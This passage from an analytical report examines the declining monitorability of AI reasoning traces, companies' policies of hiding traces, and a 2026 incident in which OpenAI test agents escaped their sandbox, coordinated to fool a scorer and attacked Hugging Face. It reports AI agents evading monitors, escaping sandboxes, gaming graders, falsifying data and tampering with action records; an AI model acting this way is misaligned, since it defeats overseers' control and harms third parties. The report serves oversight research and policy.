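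OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) then looked for causes by examining how well models can control their written traces and how well they can reason without them. Lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control over traces. OpenAI called both measures imperfect proxies but concluded that, together, they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. However, the Russian business site Инк reports that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding a monitor.

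The effect of reinforcement learning is the least settled part of this question. It lowered controllability in the early-2026 study and raised it in Astra. In the small models that Xiong and colleagues trained, it mostly improved monitorability. These experiments used different models and measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but they rule out any simple claim that reinforcement learning makes reasoning unreadable. The link between better base models and unwritten reasoning looks more consistent.

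AISI's own measurements appeared in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

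AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

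That monitor read only actions, so the result is not direct evidence about whether reasoning is readable. It does weaken the idea that companies can monitor models' actions instead if they can no longer read their reasoning. The result also came from an Anthropic model, which makes it harder to blame the whole trend on one company's choices.

### The charge about Astra's architecture

Press reports claiming that Astra was a looped Transformer drew an angry reaction. *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a software vendor's guide, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as writing that the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exist in the AI industry." Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reporting was confused. He said the depth of computation in the company's latest models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4."

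That reply neither confirms nor denies looping, since a model that ran GPT-4's layers twice would also fit the comparison. Outsiders can't check the comparison because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model. If Pachocki is right, however, Astra's design does not let it reason at great length without writing. It may have room for slightly more unwritten steps than GPT-4 had in 2023, but most of its skill at using them must come from something other than its design.

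OpenAI also said in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for Astra's increased controllability. That statement doesn't cover unwritten reasoning, which looping would be expected to affect first and which, according to the card, rose along with controllability. Two months later, OpenAI reported that some architectural changes do improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover makes the same point about looped designs. So architecture may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. Sify, an Indian technology site, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that it did, and that Raschka considers the connection much weaker than some headlines suggest.

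The strongest version of the claim about motive appears in an opinion column in the South African newspaper Business Day. Galetti, a research associate in philosophy at the University of Johannesburg, suggests that OpenAI benefits from a design that hides reasoning because a company needn't disclose what it doesn't know. Galetti links this to the Hugging Face break-in and to OpenAI's planned public share sale, which the company postponed on September 8, but admits that "some speculation is required."

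The dates don't support the argument, because OpenAI almost certainly chose Astra's architecture before the break-in. A developer has to settle a model's architecture before training it, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than two months after the break-in. OpenAI could still have wanted less evidence of misconduct for reasons that predate the break-in, but the column cites no document or witness showing that it did. A company that wanted to remain ignorant could also simply have skipped the tests. OpenAI ran them, published the results, and said that it was monitoring all of Astra's traffic that involved tools, inside and outside the company, "with significant compute cost."

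Galetti's other suggestion, that looping might improve a model's performance and help its developer stay ahead of competitors, is more plausible. Developers often adopt new architectures for such reasons. Commerce would then have influenced the design without anyone wanting to hide the reasoning. OpenAI's public statements do not rule this out.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that monitorability fell and calls preserving it a core goal of the company's research. In mitigation, it says that the worrying findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

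The second point rests partly on a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Astra received 34 flags, and Sol 73, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. An AI monitor raised the flags, so a model could receive fewer of them simply because its reasoning reveals less. This effect is probably limited, because much of the conduct this severe is visible in the models' actions. Astra also mentioned more than three times as often as Sol that it might be in a test. When OpenAI excluded those cases for both models, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags at this level of severity.

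Outside testers reported more mixed results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs on one task, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra's runs contained so many mentions of being evaluated that Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. Astra did worse in AISI's simulated hacking tests, completing an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express.

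Better behaviour is also an awkward defence of lower monitorability. If Astra really does misbehave less, the public is safer for now. But part of the evidence that a model behaves well comes from reading its reasoning, and that evidence becomes less convincing as the reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it warned that if monitorability declined similarly in later generations, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors could detect many kinds of misconduct.

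### By-product or choice?

Ordinary progress in capability is the best-supported explanation for the decline. As models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing it down, even if no developer wants this. OpenAI also said it was "fairly confident" that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, which is evidence against the most deliberate way a developer could cause the decline. Outsiders can't inspect the training to verify OpenAI's claim, but it is consistent with AISI's finding that the decline extends across recent models.

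Commerce still matters, because companies improve their models in order to sell them, and it also affects how they respond once the by-product appears. At the medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra wrote much shorter traces than Sol and scored lower on almost every monitorability test. Most of the difference in scores disappeared in longer traces, so OpenAI could probably recover some monitorability by having Astra reason for longer, which would be a version of the monitorability tax. Инк lists the wish to cut computing costs as one cause of the loss of transparency. OpenAI's assurance about direct pressure doesn't settle whether other parts of Astra's training favoured brevity.

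Developers may also be able to repair traces that have become harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. It uses no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy one. The training improved monitorability in all three models tested. Their traces had all become less monitorable, and they included one model trained to write shorter traces and one trained against a monitor. Nobody has shown that this would work on a model like Astra. If it did, a developer could no longer describe an unreadable trace simply as the result of progress, because the developer would have chosen not to pay for the extra training.

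The clearest choice so far has been OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its system card, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage. In September, OpenAI had written that it would not accept further declines in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close the new model came to it. OpenAI does sometimes hold a model back, since it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra between the pledge and the November release, though over other safety failings.

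## What can customers and outside researchers see of a model's reasoning, and do they use it?

Few people outside OpenAI can check what the company reports about Astra's traces, because it doesn't show them to customers. The policy dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model. The release announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), printed o1-preview's reasoning on several chosen problems and explained why customers would not see such text in their own work.

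OpenAI said it decided to hide the traces after weighing several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. It explained that a trace is useful for monitoring only if the model can write freely, so it could not train the trace to follow company policy or please users. It also didn't want customers to read traces that lacked this training. It did not explain the role of competitive advantage. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To partly make up for them, it trained the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answers and gave users a summary of the reasoning.

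The announcement doesn't make clear which reason mattered most, but OpenAI has a different policy for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells the businesses and researchers who run these models that they can use the raw traces for analysis and safety research. It advises them not to show the traces to end users, because the text may contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions. OpenAI could offer business customers of its closed models the same arrangement, but it doesn't, which suggests that competitive advantage is a major reason. However, raw traces from a more capable model may also contain more dangerous material.

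Customers pay for the reasoning text they can't read. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, a developer's early reaction to o1. In a sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens (86%) are hidden reasoning.

### How visible reasoning helps a rival

A rival that wants to distil a model can start by buying ordinary access and sending it a large number of questions. It records the replies, throws out those with wrong final answers, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. For a question x and a recorded reply made up of tokens y₁ to y_N, the training reduces

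L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each recorded token. This is ordinary next-token training, carried out on another company's text.

Suppose the question is a hard competition problem whose answer is 204. If the rival has only the answer, the sum contains one or two terms, and the student learns nothing from them about how to get there. A 5,000-token trace adds 5,000 terms, including those for the places where the original model noticed a mistake and tried something else.

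The rival could instead use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o1. But a model that solves this problem once in 1,000 attempts will need 1,000 attempts on average to produce one success to reward. A recorded trace provides a success immediately. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 100,000 such traces would cost $5,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. A summary would give the rival's model the main ideas but few of the steps.

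According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a Social Science Research Council commentary, OpenAI accused its Chinese rival DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to create the reasoning model R1. The commentary includes no evidence for or against the charge.

Even if the charge is true, it is weak evidence that hiding traces works. OpenAI was already withholding o1's raw traces, so DeepSeek would have had to work from answers, summaries or other models, unless it found a way round the policy. If the charge is false, DeepSeek built R1 without OpenAI's help. Either way, a rival had a popular reasoning model within months of o1's release, so hiding the traces didn't protect OpenAI's lead for long, though it may have made R1 slower or more expensive to build.

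DeepSeek showed R1's full traces to every user. Its 2025 guide for programmers, as reproduced on the site Apidog, told customers they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* calls the open traces hugely popular and says they put pressure on Western developers to open theirs. A company that is trying to catch up and already gives its model away has less to lose from showing traces than the company it is chasing. Some users found that reading the traces helped them verify how the model reached its conclusions.

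### What customers receive now

The pressure from R1 either did not last or did not work. The table shows what the companies offer developers who build on their models. It draws on OpenAI's guide to reasoning with GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's *Thinking*, both as of November 2026, Google's *Gemini thinking* from September, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* from August. The entry on OpenAI's summaries comes from its June guide, which covered GPT-5.5.

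| Developer | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted record | What a customer can read without changing any settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | On request; may require the customer to verify its organisation | Yes, when OpenAI isn't storing the conversation | The answer only |
| Anthropic (recent models) | No | On request | Yes | The answer only |
| Google | No | On request | Yes | The answer only |
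| DeepSeek (V4) | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | The raw trace and the answer |

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* called it the most open of the companies because it showed full reasoning. That was true of Claude Sonnet 3.7, but customers using the Claude 4 models received summaries and had to contact the sales team for the full text, according to the October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic now tells customers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought." Up to Claude Opus 4.6, they automatically received a summary that was more detailed at the start. From Opus 4.7 onwards, the reasoning field is blank unless they ask for a summary.

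Anthropic says the main benefit of leaving the field blank is that the answer starts to appear sooner. The customer still pays for all the reasoning. Anthropic also says that summaries prevent misuse, but doesn't specify what kind. On several recent models, asking for the internal reasoning to be written out in the answer may trigger a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction". Judging by that label, distillation is probably part of the concern, though Anthropic doesn't say so on that page.

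OpenAI moved slightly in the other direction. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reports that programmers who used o1 at its launch did not get even a summary, but can now request one. The two companies' policies were once far apart and are now nearly the same.

Customers who request a reasoning summary don't always get one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported a response from August 2025 with 12 empty summaries. In a later thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, someone reproduced the fault on three models when requesting the shortest type of summary. These look like software faults, and nothing in either thread suggests that OpenAI meant to conceal anything. But a deployer that relied on summaries for its records would have had gaps in them.

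The encrypted record exists because a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. The developer sends the customer an encrypted copy, the customer's software returns it with the next message, and the developer's server decrypts it. Anthropic describes its version as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. So the shop owner's bookkeeping software may already hold the sentence showing that the model can't explain the £12, but neither she nor the software company can read it.

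Customers can also see how many tokens the model used for reasoning, since both OpenAI and Google report the number. An outsider could use this to notice that a new model writes much shorter traces than the old one on the same tasks. OpenAI found that short traces accounted for much of Astra's lower monitorability, so the count is worth tracking, though it doesn't show what the model wrote.

### What an auditor or injured customer loses

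Suppose the bookkeeping model invents small bank charges for a year and the tax authority fines the shop owner. Her bank statements prove that the charges are false. She also wants to know whether the model misread something or knowingly made the numbers fit, because knowing fabrication would be much stronger evidence that the developer should have caught the problem. The raw trace would help answer that, but the summary, "resolved the remaining difference," fits both explanations. A court might order the developer to produce the raw trace, but only if the developer still has it.

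An auditor who sees only summaries also can't tell why something is missing from them. In Anthropic's system, a different model writes the summary. If the summary doesn't mention the bank charge, the first model may never have mentioned it, or the second may have left it out as unimportant. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but checking this requires comparing them with the raw traces, and only the developer has both. In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* said that no tools existed to assess how faithful summaries were.

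METR's experiment with GPT-5, in which reading the reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate from 52% to 80%, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of that improvement that survives when monitors read summaries instead. They would then catch

52 + 28*s*

percent. If *s* is a half, they catch 66%, and if it is a tenth, they catch about 55%, hardly better than not reading the reasoning at all. METR did not measure *s*, and it probably varies with the kind of misconduct. A summariser that keeps the main ideas may well preserve an elaborate plan while dropping a single sentence about £12.

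Outside researchers read raw traces when they can get them, as Bürger, Xiong and their colleagues did with open models. The public learns about the raw traces of the most capable closed models mainly from their developers, or from organisations such as METR that the developers have given access. Independent researchers can study the reasoning of models they can download, but they then have to guess how far the results apply to Astra or Claude. They can't examine a closed model's internal activity instead, because that requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

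### The case for secrecy

A company could accept all of this and still have a good reason not to publish raw traces. The Frontier Model Forum argues that if the public could read the traces, developers would come under pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" them, which would make them look better but reveal less. It declines to recommend public disclosure for this reason, which is also why it advises against training traces to look nice.

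A bookkeeping model might consider inventing an invoice, write that this would be dishonest, and report the shortfall to the owner, as it should. If a newspaper printed only the first half of the trace under an alarming headline, the company's executives might ask the engineers to make sure no customer reads such a thing again. The quickest way would be to penalise the model for writing about invented invoices. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, that kind of penalty taught a model to hide its cheating.

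Showing customers only summaries reduces this pressure. In Anthropic's arrangement, the reasoning model never receives the summary of its own reasoning, so a reassuring summary doesn't directly teach it to reason in a more reassuring way.

The Forum's members also benefit commercially from keeping traces private, so some suspicion of their argument is reasonable. Baker and colleagues tested only its second half, the effect of penalising what a trace contains. The first half, that publishing traces would lead developers to penalise their contents, is a prediction about how companies respond to embarrassment. DeepSeek has published its models' traces since R1, so they would be an obvious place to test that prediction. But if the traces were unusually tidy, it would be hard to tell whether publication was the cause, because DeepSeek also trains its models differently from its Western rivals.

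The prediction seems plausible enough to count against publishing every trace, but it doesn't justify hiding traces from everyone. The Forum's brief contains no objection to letting auditors read them in confidence.

### Could auditors read the traces in confidence?

METR has already done so, in its pilot audit of four developers and after the Hugging Face break-in, so the arrangement is practical. It also addresses most of the worry about distillation, because the developer can keep the text on its own computers, limit who reads it and forbid any other use by contract. Some risk of a leak remains, but a company takes a similar risk with its own engineers, who sometimes leave to work for competitors.

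The Forum's concern is harder to address. An auditor who reads traces for a living won't be shocked by an ugly sentence, so most of the pressure from embarrassment disappears. But if the auditor's findings can delay a launch, the developer has a new reason to train models not to write what auditors look for. In the earlier hypothetical example, a 30-day delay postponed $300 million in revenue, and avoiding that is probably a stronger motive than avoiding a bad headline.

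An auditor, unlike a newspaper reader, can inspect the training records. If those records show that the developer rewarded or penalised the content of the traces, the auditor can give the traces less weight as evidence. Auditors therefore need access to the training records as well as the traces. If they have both, confidential reading would probably protect the honesty of the traces better than publication would. That protection would also depend on the auditor being willing to press a developer that may be paying for the audit.

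*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes several levels of access. Businesses that use AI in critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. For a developer worried about distillation, the businesses are the riskiest group, because any of them could be a competitor or pass the text to one. Anthropic evidently considered that risk manageable in some cases, since in 2025 it invited customers who needed full traces to contact its sales team.

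Privacy is another obstacle. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. A trace from a hospital's system might contain a patient's diagnosis, which the patient has not agreed to let an auditor read. The developer could remove such details first, but then it would again be deciding what the auditor sees.

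None of this directly helps the shop owner, who has no auditor, but the encrypted record might. If her software company kept its encrypted copy, the developer could unlock it for an expert whom both sides trusted, and the expert could read what the model wrote even if the developer had deleted its own copy. This would work only while the developer kept the key, and perhaps not with every company, since Google describes its record as a representation of the model's reasoning state, which may not be readable text. The companies built these records so that a model could continue a task, and using one as evidence would require their cooperation.

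### Do deployers look?

There is no public evidence on how often deployers read the reasoning they can get. The forum threads show that a few customers noticed when summaries disappeared, but people who complain about a missing feature are not typical customers. Recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return no readable reasoning by default, and most busy programmers leave many settings unchanged, so probably few deployers read summaries regularly.

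Cost gives customers a reason not to read a model's reasoning. Suppose an accounting service uses a model for 2,000 reconciliations a day, each with a 250-word summary. A clerk reading 250 words a minute would need about 33 hours to read a day's summaries, which would cost about $1,300 at $40 an hour. The raw traces, at 10,000 tokens or about 7,500 words each, would take 1,000 hours and cost $40,000. An AI monitor at the earlier price of $0.50 per million tokens could read all 20 million tokens for $10.

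Hiding the traces therefore rules out the cheapest useful check, which is to monitor the raw traces. A deployer can monitor the summaries for even less than $10, but the monitor will miss whatever they leave out. It can also have the monitor check the model's actions against bank statements and invoices, which would catch the £12 and may be a better use of the money for this kind of work. Checking actions is a poorer substitute for reading the traces where nobody has an independent record of the right answer. A deployer that wants to monitor raw traces can switch to an open model such as DeepSeek's, if that model is good enough for the work and the deployer's customers will accept it.

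Many deployers will rely on a human approver instead. A clerk who approves 480 entries in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. If the model doubles the number of entries and the firm hires nobody, the clerk has 30 seconds. The firm can still say that a person approved every entry, and can blame that person if something goes wrong. A summary can make this worse, because a phrase like "resolved the remaining difference" sounds like a reason to approve the entry.

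Research on programmers comes closest to this situation. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers who were required to double their output. Their study is relevant to how much checking people can do when the volume of work rises, but it isn't evidence about whether reviewers read reasoning traces.

Deployers have the same legal reason as developers to keep fewer records. Suppose the accounting service keeps its summaries, and one contains the line "could not explain £12, entered as bank charge," which nobody read. When the shop owner sues, her lawyer finds the line in the firm's files and argues that the firm ignored a warning. A cautious manager might conclude that it is safer not to request summaries, particularly when the default is to receive none. But the same log could also protect the firm if it shows no sign of trouble, or shows that a clerk checked the entry properly.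 Which consideration matters more will depend on the deployer's legal duties to keep records and supervise the system.

Deployers therefore have interests of their own, and may not check a model's reasoning even if developers let them. Ansari lists them among four groups that might undermine controls, along with developers, end users and people who modify models. He rates the technology for 15 of his 20 methods for governing AI in use as already in commercial service, but says this holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has no more than moderate technical ability. An accounting firm that turns off summaries to avoid a lawsuit isn't cooperating in that sense, even if it has done nothing illegal. The encrypted record suits such a firm, because the firm can't be blamed for ignoring reasoning it couldn't read.

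## Has commercial pressure weakened scrutiny inside AI companies?

Unlike deployers, developers can't say that a model's reasoning was hidden from them, because they can keep the raw traces. If nobody at a developer reads them, commercial pressure is an obvious possible cause, but staff also miss things because they are busy, badly organised or too confident in some other safeguard.

Each case raises three questions: what scrutiny was missing or cut, what evidence shows that commercial pressure was the reason, and what else could explain it. Motive is usually the hardest to establish, because companies publish what they did much more often than why.

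### Shorter tests and late system cards

In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a later reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

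A person testing o3 said that demand for the technology had made OpenAI want to release it faster, which is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive. However, the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI's explanation was that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can do a week's work in an afternoon, but they check for problems that somebody has already thought of and might well miss something that took human testers two months to notice.

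System cards were also late or missing that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google may have finished its tests before the release, so the late card is weak evidence that it skipped testing. But outsiders could not object to the results until people were already using the model. It is unclear whether the card was late because of commercial pressure or slow paperwork.

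Days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reporting later improved, at least for its main models. It published GPT-6 Astra's system card in the same month it released the model, and included the unwelcome results on monitorability. But prompt publication doesn't necessarily mean that testers had enough time.

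### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to commit to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

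This change removed a promise about what would happen if people at Anthropic found something alarming in reasoning traces, though it did not stop them from reading the traces. The promise mattered because scrutiny is genuine only if its findings can change decisions.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) includes part of this reasoning. The paused developer is in the same position as the developer in the earlier game that keeps its reasoning readable while its rival switches. Anthropic describes the loss as the world's and not its own, but both losses would come from Anthropic falling behind. A company that didn't care about money could have made the same change if it believed that it made the frontier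 safer, and so could a company that wanted an excuse to keep selling. Competition was plainly a reason for the change, but we can't tell how much profit mattered.

If Anthropic would have broken its old pledge under pressure, the new policy has an advantage, because the public learns more from a weaker promise that the company intends to keep. But the old pledge gave AI companies one of their few public assurances that a rival might hold back.

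### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant them to work alone, without internet access. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, and they found one another through an improvised message board. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and roughly 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

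The attack on Hugging Face's systems lasted from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that warnings had reached the company's staff well before it began.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet against the rules | The significance did not become apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
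| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
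| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and on July 20 connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI noticed the precursors more than six weeks before the attack, and Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. Hugging Face's disclosure said that it did not yet know which model the attacker had used (Willison, 2026). OpenAI learned which model it was partly by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them, but Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

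The agents wrote out their reasoning throughout, and OpenAI kept enough of it for METR to review about 1,300 transcripts afterwards. But OpenAI was not monitoring that reasoning during the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company monitored traces in many frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. The alerts in June and July came from tools that monitor networks, accounts and services.

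Anyone reading the traces would have found plenty of evidence of misbehavior. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. At least 20% of the agents that METR studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that because OpenAI tries not to train on traces, the agents may have learned not to worry about who reads them. If so, the restraint that Baker and colleagues recommended had worked. OpenAI had accepted that part of the monitorability tax and kept an honest record, but nobody was reading it.

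### Would reading the traces have stopped it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood, after using hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. It also did not give a false-alarm rate.

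Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misconduct in one agent's record is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If a monitor had the 5% false-alarm rate found in METR's earlier experiment, 20,000 innocent runs would have produced 1,000 false alerts for staff to clear while the attack was developing.

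Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is more sceptical that AI monitors can keep agents under control. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research investigator, who found that AI analysis of the transcripts was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. But Greenblatt's team gave AI a harder task than monitoring. The AI had to reconstruct several days of collaboration from over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, whereas a monitor only has to detect an agent writing that it is attacking another company.

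The events of June 27 are a better reason for doubt. Staff traced an alert to the right test and found the message board, but still let the run continue. They might have responded the same way to a second alert in July. Reading the traces would have given them much clearer evidence of what the agents intended, but somebody would still have had to decide to stop a test that the company wanted to finish.

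### What the investigators could see

METR and Redwood saw far more than outsiders usually do. OpenAI invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. To check how complete the set was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

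OpenAI supplied the computing credits for the work, worth about $400,000. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the investigators reviewed many transcripts more than once. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

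OpenAI also chose the dates of the inquiry, which ran from June 26 to July 13 and so left out the sighting in late May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure later in July. OpenAI and METR had also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR could therefore describe in detail what the agents did and what they wrote as they worked, but could not investigate why nobody at OpenAI was reading what they wrote.

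A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong posting of METR's report, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has to American air crashes. METR considered the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since OpenAI gave the investigators a lot of material about its agents but very little about its own decisions.

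### Was commerce the reason nobody was reading?

OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring where it thought the risk was highest. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it was most worried about frontier training runs and internal deployments because they could combine advanced abilities with access to sensitive systems. ExploitGym agents were supposed to be in a sealed environment, so a monitor may have seemed unnecessary.

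OpenAI also points out that it runs such tests with reduced safeguards to measure what a model can really do. That is a good reason to switch off a filter that blocks hacking, but it doesn't explain the lack of a monitor, which can read the traces without interfering. OpenAI later ran a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks with its safeguards in "observation-only mode," according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). It could presumably have done something similar in July.

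Cost may have been part of the reason the monitor was missing. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors. That is much more than Anthropic's newer misuse filter needs, so the cost of computing can't yet be dismissed as an excuse. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the hack. At a 20% overhead, the same money would have paid to monitor agents using between $20 million and $75 million of computing. In hindsight, leaving out the monitor looks like a false economy, but these estimates don't show that anyone at OpenAI did so to save money.

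The pattern is consistent with a commercial motive. OpenAI was reading the traces of most of its internal coding agents, whose faults would harm its own code, while the agents whose traces nobody was reading harmed another company. But engineers who sincerely trusted the sealed environment would have chosen the same priorities.

The decision on June 27 is just as hard to interpret. The on-call staff may have felt pressure to keep the tests on schedule. They may also have thought that agents taking a hacking test were bound to cause some strange network activity. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasoning, and the LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises that omission. The messages the staff exchanged that day would probably be better evidence about commercial pressure than many more transcripts from the agents.

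When OpenAI reviewed old traces, it found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs at the time, but its accounts don't make clear whether this was one of them. If it was, the monitors missed the trend or nobody acted on it. Otherwise, the gap in monitoring affected training as well as evaluations.

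OpenAI's technical report does not link the missing monitor or the June decision to the company's planned share sale, and METR's inquiry did not cover the question. A planned sale gives a company a reason to keep releases on schedule, but also a reason to avoid a scandal, so we can't tell from the plan alone which reason had more influence.

Commercial pressure may well have contributed, but the public evidence better supports two other explanations: OpenAI trusted the sealed environment too much, and its warnings did not reach people who understood them. The company acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of trouble.

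### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now aims to monitor traces in every workload where a model is connected to tools. By late August it required this for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, the requirement covers any use with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful monitors, which read the available reasoning and the model's actions.

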